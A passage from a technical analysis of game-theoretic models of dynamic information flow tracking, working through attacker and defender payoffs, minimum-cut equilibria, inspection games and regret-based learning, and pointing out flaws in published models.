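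Which rule is more realistic depends on what the reward stands for. Access to a machine is worth little after the defender has found the intruder and closed the backdoor, but the attacker keeps any information already stolen. In this attack, the initial compromise and the foothold mainly provide access, while reconnaissance provides information. If the attacker keeps only the 200 for reconnaissance after detection, the expected payoff at 17% is −59, so the attacker still stays out.

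A modeller can choose between these possibilities by setting a different detection penalty for each stage. Under the keep rule, penalties of 2,000, 2,100, 2,300 and 2,800 would reproduce the forfeit rule, because the amounts above 2,000 cancel the rewards earned so far. This is clearer than leaving the choice implicit in how a probability is defined.

### An attacker already inside

At a risk of 20% per stage, the keep rule gives:

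- Stage 4: 0.8 × 1,200 − 0.2 × 2,000 = 560.
- Stage 3: 0.8 × (500 + 560) − 400 = 448.
- Stage 2: 0.8 × (200 + 448) − 400 = 118.
- Stage 1: 0.8 × (100 + 118) − 400 = −225.

An attacker who has not yet started expects to lose 225 and stays away, but one who has already completed the initial compromise continues because the expected gain from going on is 118. The 100 already earned does not affect this decision.

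This could easily happen in practice. Suppose the risk is 15% per stage when a group breaks in, and the defender then raises it to 20% after hearing of attacks on similar companies. The change deters new attackers but does not persuade the group already inside to leave.

Under the forfeit rule, an attacker who has completed the first stage quits. Going on to the end has an expected total of 0.8³ × 2,000 − (1 − 0.8³) × 2,000 = 48, which is less than the 100 already earned. The earlier reward affects the decision here because continuing puts it at risk.

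The break-even risks given earlier for an attacker who counts later stages assumed the keep rule. Under the forfeit rule, they are all lower:

| Stage about to begin | Attacker keeps earlier rewards | Attacker forfeits them |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Initial compromise | 17.3% | 15.9% |
| 2. Reconnaissance | 21.7% | 19.3% |
| 3. Foothold | 28.4% | 24.2% |
| 4. Exfiltration | 37.5% | 30.0% |

With these values, the choice of rule affects the decision to start an attack only if the risk is between 15.9% and 17.3%. Few defenders could estimate their detection rate that precisely. The rule matters more for an attacker already inside, because this range widens to 7.5 percentage points by the last stage.

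With different stage rewards, the rule could affect how far an attack goes without affecting whether it starts. If each stage were worth 500, an attacker would start at any risk below 20% under either rule. At 18%, an attacker who keeps earlier rewards would try to complete all four stages, whereas one who forfeits them would quit after completing the first. The defender should therefore expect to lose 500 under the forfeiture rule and far more under the other.

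Under both rules, keeping an attacker out takes a lower risk of detection than making one leave. The stage at which detection can happen also matters. If the defender could catch attackers only in stage 4, every attacker would start, because the first three stages would yield 800 with no risk of being caught. If the defender could catch them only in stage 1, a 50% risk there would be enough to remove any expected gain from starting. It would then make no difference whether caught attackers keep or forfeit their earlier rewards, because they would not have any.

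If the defender relies on the first stage alone, an attacker who gets through it can complete the rest without risk of detection. This approach also requires the most detection where the signs of an attack are faintest.

### How later models add up payoffs

The later multi-stage models by the same researchers avoid the ambiguity by granting each reward as it occurs. *A Reinforcement Learning Approach for Dynamic Information Flow Tracking Games* gives the attacker a stage's reward when it moves to one of that stage's targets. A later detection adds a penalty but doesn't cancel the reward, so the keep rule applies. Sahabandu does the same in a discounted version of the game.

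The discount can make late stages almost worthless. Sahabandu's dissertation tests discount factors of 0.55, 0.75 and 0.95 per step. A reward ten steps away keeps 60% of its value at 0.95, but only 0.25% at 0.55. The dissertation therefore recommends a factor close to 1 for attackers who plan over long periods.

Both models allow a separate detection penalty for each stage. In the discounted game, the penalty can't increase from one stage to the next, so the game can't reproduce the forfeit rule, which requires increasing penalties. The reinforcement learning paper has no such restriction.

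The two models also change the payoff for quitting. The attacker has to choose an entry point, so it cannot stay out for a payoff of 0, and it is penalized for quitting after that. With the published four-stage values and a 20% risk per stage, an attacker who would lose 300 by quitting at the outset would go ahead despite expecting to lose 225.

Sahabandu uses a single-stage game with a reward of 500 and a detection penalty of 500, in which the attacker also loses 500 by quitting. A 50% detection risk would be the break-even point only if the attacker could stay out without a penalty. Because quitting is as bad as detection here, the attacker never gains by giving up, and no level of risk can deter it.

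*A Reinforcement Learning Approach for Dynamic Information Flow Tracking Games* also changes the objective to each player's average payoff per step over an endless series of attacks. After success, detection or quitting, the attacker returns to the start and tries again. This suits a persistent group, but oddly, an attacker who expects to lose the same amount on every attempt does better by taking a longer route, because the loss is spread over more steps.

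In the single-target game of *Dynamic Information Flow Tracking for Detection of Advanced Persistent Threats*, the attacker receives no reward until the game ends.

### The defender's total

Calculating the defender's expected payoff requires the cost of monitoring. Suppose each stage has one node that every route must pass and that the attack crosses only in that stage. The defender always tags and inspects there, at a cost of 1.67 each, and applies the one relevant rule, which costs 50, with probability 17%. The expected cost per node is then 1.67 + 1.67 + 0.17 × 50, or about 11.8, and the four nodes together cost about 47.

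The same ambiguity affects the defender. The losses from completed stages may stand after a detection, or the detection may cancel them, as it does in the state-by-state formula. Including the monitoring cost, the defender's payoffs at a 17% risk per stage are:

| Ending | Probability | Earlier losses stand | Detection cancels them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection in stage 1 | 17.0% | +1,953 | +1,953 |
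| Detection in stage 2 | 14.1% | +1,853 | +1,953 |
| Detection in stage 3 | 11.7% | +1,653 | +1,953 |
| Detection in stage 4 | 9.7% | +1,153 | +1,953 |
| All four stages complete | 47.5% | −2,047 | −2,047 |
| Expected payoff if the attacker attacks | | −73 | +54 |
| Payoff if the attacker stays out | | −47 | −47 |

For most organisations, the defender's losses from earlier stages should stand after detection, even if the attacker forfeits the corresponding rewards. An organisation that catches an intruder in stage 4 still has to clean up after the first three stages. If detection cancels those losses, the defender is better off under attack than left alone, which is a sign that the payoffs are wrong.

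Under the keep rule, a small increase in monitoring can have a large effect at this point. Raising the risk from 17% to 17.5% per stage adds 1 to the defender's costs but lowers the attacker's expected payoff from +25 to −18. The attacker stays out, and the defender's payoff improves from −73 to −48. As with the guarded door, this works only if the attacker believes the defender will keep up the monitoring.

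The result also depends on detection needing only one rule at each node. If detection required all 30, as in the general analysis, the lowest-cost way to reach a 17% chance of detection would be to apply each rule about 94% of the time. Monitoring the four nodes would then cost about 5,670, nearly three times the loss from a completed attack, so the defender would do better to switch off monitoring and accept the theft.

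## Best replies and the equilibrium of an attack with one target

An attack with one stage and one target is the easiest version of the game to solve. The attacker can win only one reward, and the defender can stop the attack at any point before it reaches the target. The modeller first works out each player's best reply.

### The attacker's best route

Suppose the attacker knows the probability of detection at each node, d_i. If the checks at different nodes are independent, the probability of passing a whole route unseen is the product of (1 − d_i) over its nodes. Computing this product for every route would be slow in a large graph. Logarithms turn the product into a sum, so the attacker can give each node a length of −ln(1 − d_i) and look for the route with the smallest total length.

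This is the shortest-path problem that route planners solve for road maps. The usual algorithm works outward from the entry point, always extending the shortest route found so far, without listing every route. It requires that no length be negative, which is true here because 1 − d_i is never more than 1. An unchecked node has length 0, a node with a 50% chance of detection has length 0.693, and a node where detection is certain has infinite length.

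In their 2018 preprint, Moothedath and colleagues use the detection probability itself as the length. This is a good approximation when the probabilities are small. At 5%, for example, the correct length is 0.051. It can pick the wrong route when they are larger:

| Route | Sum of detection probabilities | Correct length | Chance of passing unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| One check at 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.50 |
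| Two checks at 0.27 each | 0.54 | 0.629 | 0.53 |

Under the preprint's rule, the attacker takes the route with one check, although the other is safer. If the reward and the penalty were 500 each, the attacker would expect 0 from the first route and about 33 from the second. The rule can even favor a route where detection is certain over one with a 22% chance of success. Three checks that each detect the attacker with probability 0.4 add up to 1.2, while a single check that never fails counts as only 1. Sahabandu uses the correct length in the dissertation.

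Adding the probabilities is right if the defender has one inspector, who can't be in two places at once. If that inspector spends 27% of the time at each of two nodes on a route, an attacker who takes it gets through 46% of the time, so the route with one check at 0.5 is better for the attacker. The modeller therefore has to decide whether the checks are independent before choosing the lengths.

The shortest route is the best way to attack, but quitting may be better than attacking. With a reward R and a penalty P, the attacker breaks even when the risk of detection is R/(R + P), which corresponds to a route length of log(1 + R/P). If the reward is 100 and the penalty is 300, the attacker needs a better than 75% chance of getting through, so a route longer than 0.288 isn't worth taking. Moothedath and colleagues compare only routes that end at a target, so a modeller who uses their method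 has to add the comparison with quitting.

### Diminishing returns for the defender

The defender's best reply is harder to find because the value of a check depends on which other checks are in place. Suppose every attack takes the same route. One check that works half the time raises the probability of detection from 0 to 50%. A second, independent check raises it to 75%, and a third raises it to 87.5%.

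A function with diminishing returns of this kind is *submodular*, which means that adding an item to a set never brings a bigger gain than adding it to a subset of that set. Monitoring costs are additive, so subtracting them leaves the function submodular.

Moothedath and colleagues use submodularity to approximate the defender's best reply. They divide each node's inspection probability into equal steps, so that with four steps the defender can inspect a node 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the time. They treat each step as an item the defender can add, and claim that the defender's payoff is submodular. From this they conclude that an existing algorithm can find a defence worth at least half as much as the best one, using a number of payoff calculations proportional to the number of nodes times the number of steps.

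The claim of submodularity is correct if the defender makes one decision per node, such as whether to inspect there. But in their game, detection at a node requires tagging, inspection and suitable security rules, and none of these is any use without the others. Economists call such things *complements*, and their returns can increase. With half steps and no rules, the probability of detection is:

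| Tagging | Inspection | Detection | Gain from the last step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 3/4 |

The gain from the second step is three times the gain from the first, but submodularity requires that the gain never rise. If detection also needs one security rule, the gains are 1/8 and 7/8. The proof assumes that raising the settings at a node adds less when they are already high. This holds for separate checks along a route, but not for settings whose values are multiplied together at one node.

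An algorithm that builds a defence one setting at a time could leave a node unprotected even when tagging and inspecting it together would be well worth the cost. It would reject tagging alone because a tag has a cost and catches nobody without an inspection, and it would reject inspection alone for the same reason.

The guarantee of half the optimum also fails when the defender's payoffs are negative, as they often are. If the best possible payoff is −60, half of it is −30, which no defence can achieve. A modeller can add a constant to make all the payoffs non-negative, but this weakens the guarantee. If the worst payoff is −400 and the best is −60, adding 400 gives a range from 0 to 340. Half of 340 is 170, so the defender is guaranteed only an original payoff of at least −230, which is halfway between the worst and the best.

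Sahabandu's dissertation repeats both claims unchanged. It also proves a form of diminishing returns for continuous probabilities in the separate game with several attackers. The objection about complements doesn't seem to apply to that game, because the defender chooses only inspections.

A simple remedy is to make one decision per node that switches on everything needed for detection there. This restores diminishing returns and costs less. To detect 25% of attacks, a defender who tags and inspects independently at random must do each half the time. A defender who always does both together needs to do so only a quarter of the time, which halves the cost. The saving grows with the number of settings that detection needs. In the extreme case where it needs all 30 rules, monitoring four nodes with a 17% chance of detection at each would cost about 1,020 instead of 5,670. In the rest of this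 section, inspecting a node means switching on everything that detection there requires.

### The minimum-cut theorem

Sahabandu points out that the attacker can't always take the same route at equilibrium. If they did, the defender would inspect one node on that route with certainty, and the attacker would do better on another route. The defender therefore has to cover several routes at once, at the lowest possible cost.

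A *cut* is any set of nodes that blocks every route, and the minimum cut is the one with the lowest total cost. To find it, Moothedath and colleagues turn the graph into a flow network. They split each node into two nodes joined by an edge whose capacity is the cost of tagging and inspecting there, and give all other edges unlimited capacity. Standard algorithms then find the lowest-capacity set of edges that separates the entry points from the target.

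These capacities exclude security rules because a rule costs the same at every node. Excluding them can lead to the wrong cut, since cuts may contain different numbers of nodes. Suppose a defender can block an attack at one busy node, where tagging and inspection cost 16.72, or at three quiet nodes, where they cost 0.57 each. Without rules, the quiet nodes are cheaper, at 1.71 in total. If each node also needs one rule at 50, the busy node costs 66.72 and the quiet nodes cost 151.71 in total.

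The theorem in the 2018 preprint covers single-stage attacks. At a Nash equilibrium, the defender tags and inspects all the nodes of a minimum cut with equal probability, and every path the attacker uses passes through exactly one of them. If the defender inspected one of these nodes less than the others, the attacker would always go through it. Each node in a minimum cut blocks some route that the others leave open, since otherwise the defender could save money by dropping it. An attacker who has passed one cut node can therefore always reach the target without passing another, and has no reason to pass two.

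The theorem requires some detection at equilibrium, which Sahabandu adds as an assumption in the dissertation. Without it, the defender might find every defence too expensive and let the attacker through. The defender's side of the proof also requires the probability of detection to be equal on every path. Moothedath and colleagues derive this from the attacker's incentives, since an attacker would drop any path riskier than another.

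*Dynamic Information Flow Tracking for Detection of Advanced Persistent Threats* extends the theorem to inspections that make errors, with the added requirement that the probability of a false alarm be equal on every path. The proof has to rule out one path having a higher chance of both detection and a false alarm than another. It relies on the defender's inspection probabilities at any moment adding up to at most 1, which isn't enough to rule this out. For example, the defender could inspect the malicious flow and a harmless one with probability 40% each on one path, and 10% each on the other. Both totals are below 1, but detection and a false alarm are both more likely on the first path. Equal false-alarm rates are therefore better treated as an assumption.

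In the same paper, the defender inspects each node in the cut with probability 1/min(W, r), where W is the number of tagged flows and r is the number of nodes in the cut. With three flows and two cut nodes, this probability is 50%. The 2024 journal version keeps this formula.

The formula contains no rewards, penalties or costs. With only one tagged flow, it sets the probability of inspection to 1. As in the door game, this is not an equilibrium if inspection is accurate and the attacker can quit. The formula can hold only if attacking is still worthwhile at the recommended inspection rate and the cost of inspection is low compared with the value of what it protects. The first condition holds in the paper's experiments with three flows, because the reward and penalty are both 1,000 and the probability of detection is at most 50%.

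Those experiments average the results of 1,000 trials, and the simulated attacker picks a random route in each. The defender does better inspecting the cut nodes 50% of the time than 40% or 20%. It also does better with the minimum cut than with a higher-cost cut, and worst with a set of nodes that leaves some routes open. These results support the choice of nodes, but they are weak evidence of an equilibrium because the attacker doesn't react to the defence. More inspection will look better against an attacker who never quits or changes route, as long as the inspection cost is low.

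In the 2018 preprint, Moothedath and colleagues instead look for probabilities at which the defender can't gain by changing any one setting. Suppose tagging and inspection cost 40 each, detection is worth 400 more to the defender than a missed attack, and the attack always passes through this node. Their condition holds when each measure is on 10% of the time, independently of the other. The defender then detects 1% of attacks, which is worth 4, at a cost of 8. Using neither measure would be better by 4, and always using both would be better by 324. The defender's strategy therefore isn't a best reply, even though no change to tagging alone or inspection alone would help.

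### The attack as a flow

A derivation that assumes standing costs and perfect inspection avoids these difficulties. The defender's *stake*, S, is its payoff for catching an attack minus its payoff for letting one succeed. If an attack passes through node i with probability f_i, and the defender inspects no other node on its path, inspecting node i is worth f_i × S on average and costs c_i. The defender therefore always inspects node i if f_i is greater than c_i/S, never does if f_i is less, and is willing to randomise only if the two are equal.

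An attacker who wants to avoid certain inspection can't send more than c_i/S of the attack through any node. The probability of attack behaves like water in pipes, where each node has a capacity of c_i/S. A standard result in network theory, the max-flow min-cut theorem, establishes that the largest flow from source to target equals the capacity of the minimum cut. The attack rate at equilibrium, meaning the probability that the attacker attacks at a given opportunity, is therefore

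attack rate = cost of the minimum cut / S,

provided that the cut costs less than the stake.

If the attack rate were lower, at least one node in the cut would carry too little of the attack to be worth inspecting. The attacker could then go through that node without being inspected and would attack more often. At the full rate, the defender is indifferent about inspecting each node in the cut. It inspects each one with probability R/(R + P), the break-even risk for a single stage. The attacker is then indifferent between attacking and quitting, and neither player can gain by changing strategy alone.

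If the minimum cut costs more than the stake, the attacker can attack every time and spread the attacks thinly enough that no inspection is worth its cost. Suppose there are ten separate routes, each of which costs 50 to inspect, and the stake is 400. If the attacker uses each route 10% of the time, inspecting any one route is worth 40, which is less than it costs. The defender therefore inspects nothing and loses every time, even though inspecting a route costs only an eighth of the stake. Sahabandu's assumption that some detection takes place excludes this case. A real system with many routes could easily have a minimum cut that costs more than the stake, so the modeller should compare the two before relying on the theorem.

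### An example with two routes

Suppose two separate routes lead to a target. Inspecting costs the defender 50 a day on route A and 30 a day on route B. Each day, the attacker chooses one of the routes or stays away. The attacker gains 100 from a successful attack and loses 300 if detected. The defender gains 100 if it catches an attack and loses 300 if one succeeds, so the stake is 400.

The minimum cut contains one node on each route and costs 80. The attacker uses route A with probability 50/400 = 12.5% and route B with probability 30/400 = 7.5%, and stays away on the other 80% of days. The defender inspects each route with probability 100/400 = 25%. The total attack rate of 20% and the inspection rate of 25% are the same as at the guarded door, although the attacker now has two ways in.

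The attacker uses route A more often because it costs the defender more to inspect. The defender inspects both routes equally often, since otherwise the attacker would always choose the less inspected route. A defender who looked only at where past attacks came from would probably concentrate on route A, and the attacker could then switch to route B.

The defender spends 20 a day on average. It catches an attack on 5% of days, which brings in 5, and suffers a successful attack on 15% of days, which costs 45. Its expected payoff is −60, and the attacker's is 0. Changing one assumption at a time gives:

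| Change | Inspection of each route | Attack rate | Days with a successful attack | Defender's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 20% | 15% | −60 |
| Penalty for detection doubles to 600 | 14.3% | 20% | 17.1% | −60 |
| Both inspection costs double | 25% | 40% | 30% | −120 |
| No reward for the defender for detection | 25% | 26.7% | 20% | −80 |

As in the guarded door example, doubling the penalty changes neither the attack rate nor the defender's payoff. The defender inspects less often, so more attacks succeed, but the savings on inspection offset the extra losses. Doubling the inspection costs doubles the attack rate but doesn't change how often the defender inspects. The defender's reward for detection is hard to justify, and leaving it out raises the predicted attack rate by a third.

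The layout of the graph can also change the attack rate. If both routes passed through a shared node that cost 70 to inspect, the minimum cut would be that node alone and the attack rate would fall to 17.5%. If the shared node cost 100, the defender would do better to keep inspecting the two routes separately. Lowering the inspection cost of a node outside the minimum cut has no effect unless it changes the cut.

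Inspection errors raise both the inspection rate and the attack rate. If each inspection missed 20% of malicious flows, the defender would have to inspect each route 31% of the time to keep the attacker indifferent, and the attack rate would rise to 25%.

### Whether higher penalties reduce attacks

*Penalty has no Impact on Crime* (Tsebelis, 1990) reaches the same conclusion about ordinary crime, which it models as a game between criminals and the police. In the economic theory of crime, which goes back to Gary Becker's work in the 1960s, a criminal weighs the gain from a crime against the risk and size of the punishment. If the risk is fixed, a higher penalty deters some crimes. In Tsebelis's game the risk isn't fixed, because the police respond to a fall in crime by enforcing the law less, until crime is attractive again.

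The argument drew several replies. In *Crime and Punishment: Are One-Shot, Two-Person Games Enough?*, Bianco, Ordeshook and Tsebelis (1990) debated whether a single contest between two players is an adequate model. Weissing and Ostrom (1991) examined the result critically in *Crime and Punishment*, but accepted that Tsebelis's broader case for using game theory instead of decision theory survived the debate. Tsebelis (1993) answered in *Penalty and Crime* with two further models in which penalties still affect only the police. In one, both sides have incomplete information, and the other has more than two strategies.

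The two-route example shows why the result can still hold when the defender is uncertain about the attacker. Suppose the defender faces many possible attackers who value the target differently. The defender is still indifferent about inspecting only when the attack rate is 20%, so it inspects just enough to deter the other 80% of these attackers. With a higher penalty, less inspection is enough to deter them.

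However, the result assumes that the defender adjusts quickly. If the penalty doubled and the defender kept inspecting each route 25% of the time, the expected payoff of an attack would be −75 and the attacker would stay away. The attack rate would return to 20% only after the defender had cut back inspections. Many organisations review their monitoring once a year or less, so a higher penalty could deter attacks for some time.

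It also assumes that the defender can inspect as much as it needs to. Suppose the defender has only enough staff to inspect each route 15% of the time. With a penalty of 300, an attack has an expected payoff of 40, so the attacker attacks every day. With a penalty of 600, the defender needs to inspect only 14.3% of the time to make the attacker indifferent, which its staff can manage, and the attack rate falls from 100% to 20%. A higher penalty can therefore greatly reduce attacks on an understaffed defender.

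A third assumption is that every inspection costs the same. The first few may use idle computing time, while later ones take analysts away from other work. If the cost of one more inspection rises in proportion to the inspection rate, cutting that rate from 25% to 14.3% lowers the cost by the same proportion. The attack rate depends on this cost, so it falls from 20% to 11.4%.

The claim that penalties have no effect is therefore too strong as a general rule. In flow tracking too, a modeller can't predict the effect of a higher penalty while holding the defence fixed. In the model, lowering the defender's inspection cost seems to reduce attacks more dependably than raising penalties. Lowering this cost is also usually easier for a company, which can improve its own software but has little control over what happens to a foreign intelligence officer whose operation it uncovers.

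Chiarini and Marzano (2016), in *Is the Severity of the Penalty an Effective Deterrent?*, apply Tsebelis's game to tax evasion and warn that the probabilities in such models can be tricky to interpret. An attack rate of 20% could mean that each attacker chooses at random and attacks with 20% probability, though few intruders decide this way. It could also mean that one in five possible attackers tries, or it could describe the defender's uncertainty about a single attacker who has already decided. The equilibrium is the same under all three readings, but they require different tests because only the first two predict how often attacks will occur.

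### Committing to a rate of inspection

At equilibrium, the defender chooses its inspection rate without being able to influence the attacker. It does better if it can choose first and let the attacker see the rate. If the defender in the two-route example commits to inspecting each route slightly more than 25% of the time, an attack has a negative expected payoff, so the attacker stays away. The defender spends about 20 a day and loses nothing to attacks, compared with an expected loss of 60 at equilibrium. Committing saves it about 40 a day, although it inspects only slightly more often than at equilibrium.

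Researchers have studied this advantage in *inspection games*, which model an inspector with limited resources checking whether someone keeps to the rules. The survey *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) traces the field from arms control in the 1960s to auditing and environmental monitoring. It uses the term *leadership* when the inspector announces a strategy and commits to it. *Recursive inspection games* (Von Stengel, 2016) finds that an inspector who commits can use the same random schedule as in the equilibrium without commitment. The other party then obeys the rules as long as inspections remain, instead of sometimes breaking them.

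The commitment is hard to make believable because the defender could save 20 a day by switching off the inspections once attackers stay away. An automatic system that inspects a random quarter of the flows is more convincing than a manager's promise, especially if changing the setting requires outside approval. The defender can publish the rate without revealing which flows the system will inspect.

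Intruders also have to learn the rate. A company supervised under a treaty or by a tax authority knows who its inspector is and may receive formal notice of the procedure. An intruder has to rely on published policies, earlier attempts or the experience of other groups, and will attack anyway if these lead it to underestimate the rate.

A defender who commits also needs a reasonable estimate of the attacker's payoffs. At an inspection rate of 26%, an attacker with a reward of 100 expects to lose 4 and stays away. If the reward is really 120, the attacker expects to gain about 11 and attacks every day, and the defender's payoff falls to about −217. The defender loses much less by adding a safety margin. Inspecting each route 40% of the time costs 32 a day and deters attackers with rewards of up to 200, twice the original estimate. Deterrence would cost as much as the expected equilibrium loss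 of 60 only at an inspection rate of 75%.

With commitment, a higher penalty helps the defender. Doubling it to 600 lowers the inspection rate needed for deterrence to just over 14.3%, and the defender's cost from about 20 to about 11.4. Attackers are deterred at both penalties, so the defender gains only from lower monitoring costs. At the equilibrium without commitment, doubling the penalty would leave the defender no better off.

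The minimum cut is also the cheapest place for a committed defender to inspect if checks are independent. Two checks on the same route would each need a probability of 13.4% to reach a combined probability of 25%. If they cost the same, using both costs about 7% more than using one at 25%, because the defender sometimes pays to inspect the same attack twice. Coordinating the checks so that they never happen together would remove this extra cost.

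False alarms make commitment harder to sustain. *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games* (Avenhaus and Okada, 1992) studies inspectors who announce their procedures in advance but may accuse someone wrongly. It finds that, under reasonable assumptions, announcing the procedure still leads the other party to comply. In flow tracking, successful deterrence would mean that every alarm was false. Analysts who never saw a real attack would be tempted to ignore the alarms, and managers would be tempted to cut the budget, even though the inspections were deterring attacks.

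A fixed budget creates a related problem. Von Stengel builds on a game by Melvin Dresher in which an inspector has fewer inspections than periods to cover. Nothing deters a violation after the last inspection. A patient intruder who can tell when a company has used up its monthly budget can wait until then to attack, so the company should keep some inspections in reserve or hide how many are left.

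## Solving attacks with several stages and unknown error rates

In an attack with several stages, the modeller has to solve for all the nodes together instead of for one cut and one inspection rate. Because the defender doesn't know the stage, it has to use the same setting at Firefox for stages 1 and 4. More inspection there makes exfiltration riskier, which lowers the value of starting the attack. That changes how much inspection other nodes need.

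The defender's 960 yes-or-no settings allow about 10²⁸⁹ complete defences, and the expected payoffs multiply many probabilities together, so the equilibrium conditions are nonlinear. Moothedath and colleagues describe computing a Nash equilibrium as NP-hard in general. Strictly speaking, NP-hardness applies to questions such as whether some equilibrium gives the defender at least a given payoff. Finding any equilibrium belongs to the class PPAD, whose hardest problems most computer scientists also believe to be intractable. The 2018 paper therefore uses a correlated equilibrium instead.

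### Advice from a mediator

Suppose a mediator draws a pair of actions from a probability distribution and tells each player only its own recommended action. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if neither player can gain by deviating from its recommendation. A Nash equilibrium is the special case in which the two recommendations are independent.

At the guarded door, the payoffs put four conditions on the mediator's draw:

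- The attacker follows advice to try the door only if "no guard, try" is at least 3 times as likely as "guard, try".
- The defender follows advice not to guard only if "no guard, stay away" is at least 4 times as likely as "no guard, try".
- The attacker follows advice to stay away only if "no guard, stay away" is at most 3 times as likely as "guard, stay away".
- The defender follows advice to guard only if "guard, stay away" is at most 4 times as likely as "guard, try".

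Together, the first two conditions make "no guard, stay away" at least 12 times as likely as "guard, try", and the last two make it at most 12 times as likely. Only one draw satisfies all four conditions, and it has the same probabilities as the Nash equilibrium, with a guard on a quarter of nights and an attempt on a fifth of nights. Correlation therefore gives the players no advantage in the door example. It can help when players have some interest in common, as with drivers who obey a traffic light.

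Correlation between the attacker's and defender's choices is hard to interpret, because nobody advises both a company and its attackers. Correlation among the defender's own settings is more realistic, because the defender can use one random number to switch on tagging and inspection at a node together.

The conditions are linear in the probabilities of the joint actions, which makes a correlated equilibrium easier to find. But the modeller can't simply list those probabilities when there are 10²⁸⁹ defences. Moothedath and colleagues use a learning algorithm instead. (Their formal definition is weaker than their description of the mediator, because it considers only players who ignore the advice altogether. The algorithm aims at the stronger version, in which a player may also depart from one particular piece of advice.)

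### Learning from regret

The algorithm divides the two players into 1,081. Each of the defender's 960 settings becomes a player. So does the attacker's choice at each node in each stage, along with the choice of entry point, which makes 30 × 4 + 1 = 121. Every player on the defender's side receives the defender's payoff, and every player on the attacker's side receives the attacker's. They play the game repeatedly inside a computer:

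1. Each player starts by giving all its actions equal probability.
2. In each round, each player draws an action and observes what the others drew.
3. For every pair of actions r and s, the player calculates what it would have earned in past rounds by moving all of r's probability to s.
4. The player gives each such switch a weight that grows exponentially with those earnings, and chooses new probabilities that the weighted switches would leave unchanged.
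5. The algorithm stops when the probabilities hardly change from one round to the next.

When the only choice at a node is whether to tag, this means the player tags with probability e^(ηD) / (1 + e^(ηD)). Here D is how much more tagging would have earned than not tagging over all past rounds, and η controls the speed of learning. With η = 0.01, the tagging probability is 73% when D is 100 and 95% when D is 300.

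A player's *regret* is the extra payoff the player would have got by switching actions. When every player's average regret falls to zero, the record of joint play, meaning how often each combination of actions occurred, approaches a correlated equilibrium. This guarantee doesn't cover the latest probabilities, but the printed stopping rule checks only those. In games like the guarded door, those probabilities can keep cycling while the record converges, so a modeller should save the record and use it instead.

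Moothedath and colleagues give a limit on the work required. To come within ε of a correlated equilibrium with probability 1 − ζ, the number of payoff calculations grows at most in proportion to

[N²(M + 2) + N(Λ + 1)] / ε² × ln([N²(M + 1) + N(Λ + 1)] / ζ),

where N is the number of nodes, M the number of stages, and Λ the number of rule settings over all nodes, here 900. The paper calls this quadratic in the number of nodes and linear in the number of stages. But if each node has N rules, Λ equals N² and the work grows with the cube of N. Going from 30 nodes to 60 multiplies the first bracket by 7.3. A fifth stage adds less than 3% to it.

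The proof also contains a constant, 16. With payoffs from 0 to 1, an error of 0.01 and a 5% chance of failure, the limit is about 2.1 million rounds and 70 billion payoff calculations. Real runs should need far fewer because the limit is calculated as if every player had 30 actions, and most have two.

### What "local" costs

The result is only a *local* correlated equilibrium, a much weaker condition than it sounds, in which none of the 1,081 players can gain by deviating alone.

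If the defender leaves every setting off and the attacker completes all four stages, the attacker earns 2,000, the most it can, and the defender's payoff is −2,000. A defender player that switches on only its own setting incurs a cost and detects nothing, because no setting catches an attacker by itself. This outcome is therefore a local equilibrium of the published game. If every route passed through one node where tagging, inspection and a single rule were enough to catch the attacker, switching on all three would cost about 53 and raise the defender's payoff against this attack to about 1,947.

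The algorithm starts with each setting on half the time, which may keep it from settling on surrender. If detection needs three settings, the other two are on together a quarter of the time, so the third is worth up to 1,000 and the players learn to switch on. If detection needs all 32, the other 31 are on together about once in two billion draws, so tagging appears worthless and the players learn to switch off. At the published cost of 50, a rule is worth adding at the start only if detection needs no more than six other settings. Whether one rule or all of them must be on is a doubtful detail of the model, but it could determine whether the recommended defence includes any inspection.

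The attacker can also get stuck. If the player at node B would quit, the player who chooses the step before B gains nothing from a detour through B. The player at B has no reason to change, because the attack never reaches that node.

Two remedies are fairly simple. The modeller can make one decision per node, as for the defender's best reply, to remove the trap at individual nodes. After the algorithm stops, the modeller can also compute the attacker's best complete path and try switching whole groups of settings. If either side gains much, the result isn't an equilibrium between the real attacker and the real defender.

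### A zero-sum game in disguise

Let X be the attacker's expected payoff and K the defender's expected monitoring cost. In the published payoffs, the defender's stage losses and detection reward are the attacker's values with the sign reversed, so the defender's expected payoff is −X − K, a structure the 2018 paper does not use.

The main formula includes the cost of measures at every node, whether or not an attack passes through it, so K depends only on the defender's settings. Adding K to the attacker's payoff therefore doesn't change the attacker's best replies. The attacker's payoff becomes X + K, which is the negative of the defender's, so the original game has the same best replies and Nash equilibria as a zero-sum game.

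All equilibria then give the defender the same expected payoff, so the modeller doesn't have to guess which one will occur. The defender also has the guarantee that general-sum games lack, and gains nothing by announcing its strategy in advance. In the earlier four-stage example, a defender with a 17.5% chance of detection per stage expects a payoff of about −48 if the attacker stays out, and about −30 if the attacker disbelieves the defence and attacks anyway.

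The defender does better under attack only because it receives a doubtful reward of 2,000 for detection. Without that reward, its expected payoff would be about −1,100. The guarantee is no more credible than the mirrored payoffs used to calculate it.

In a two-player zero-sum game, each player's part of a correlated equilibrium is also an equilibrium strategy by itself, so no mediator is needed. The local version can still give the defender a poor result. In the surrender example the defender gets −2,000, although spending 53 at one node that every attack must pass through would do far better.

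The problem is still large in a zero-sum game because the defender must search a huge number of layouts, even though the attacker's best reply is an easy shortest-path calculation. The guarantee also assumes that the defender can draw a complete layout at random and keep it for the whole attack. If the defender makes a fresh draw on each visit and remembers nothing, an equilibrium may not exist. Moothedath and colleagues cite a theorem by Harold Kuhn to argue that an equilibrium exists, but that theorem requires players to remember their own earlier moves.

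The equivalence fails if the defender's costs depend on the attacker's route. Suppose monitoring costs 10 on route A and 30 on route B, and the defender pays only on the route that the attack takes. An attacker who switches from A to B raises the defender's costs by 20. In the zero-sum version, this would also raise the attacker's payoff by 20, even though the attacker gains nothing from the switch.

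It can also fail if the two sides value outcomes in different proportions. In the experiment in *A Reinforcement Learning Approach for Dynamic Information Flow Tracking Games*, the defender's stage losses are 1.5 times the attacker's stage rewards, but its detection rewards are twice the attacker's penalties, so rescaling one side's payoffs cannot make both pairs equal.

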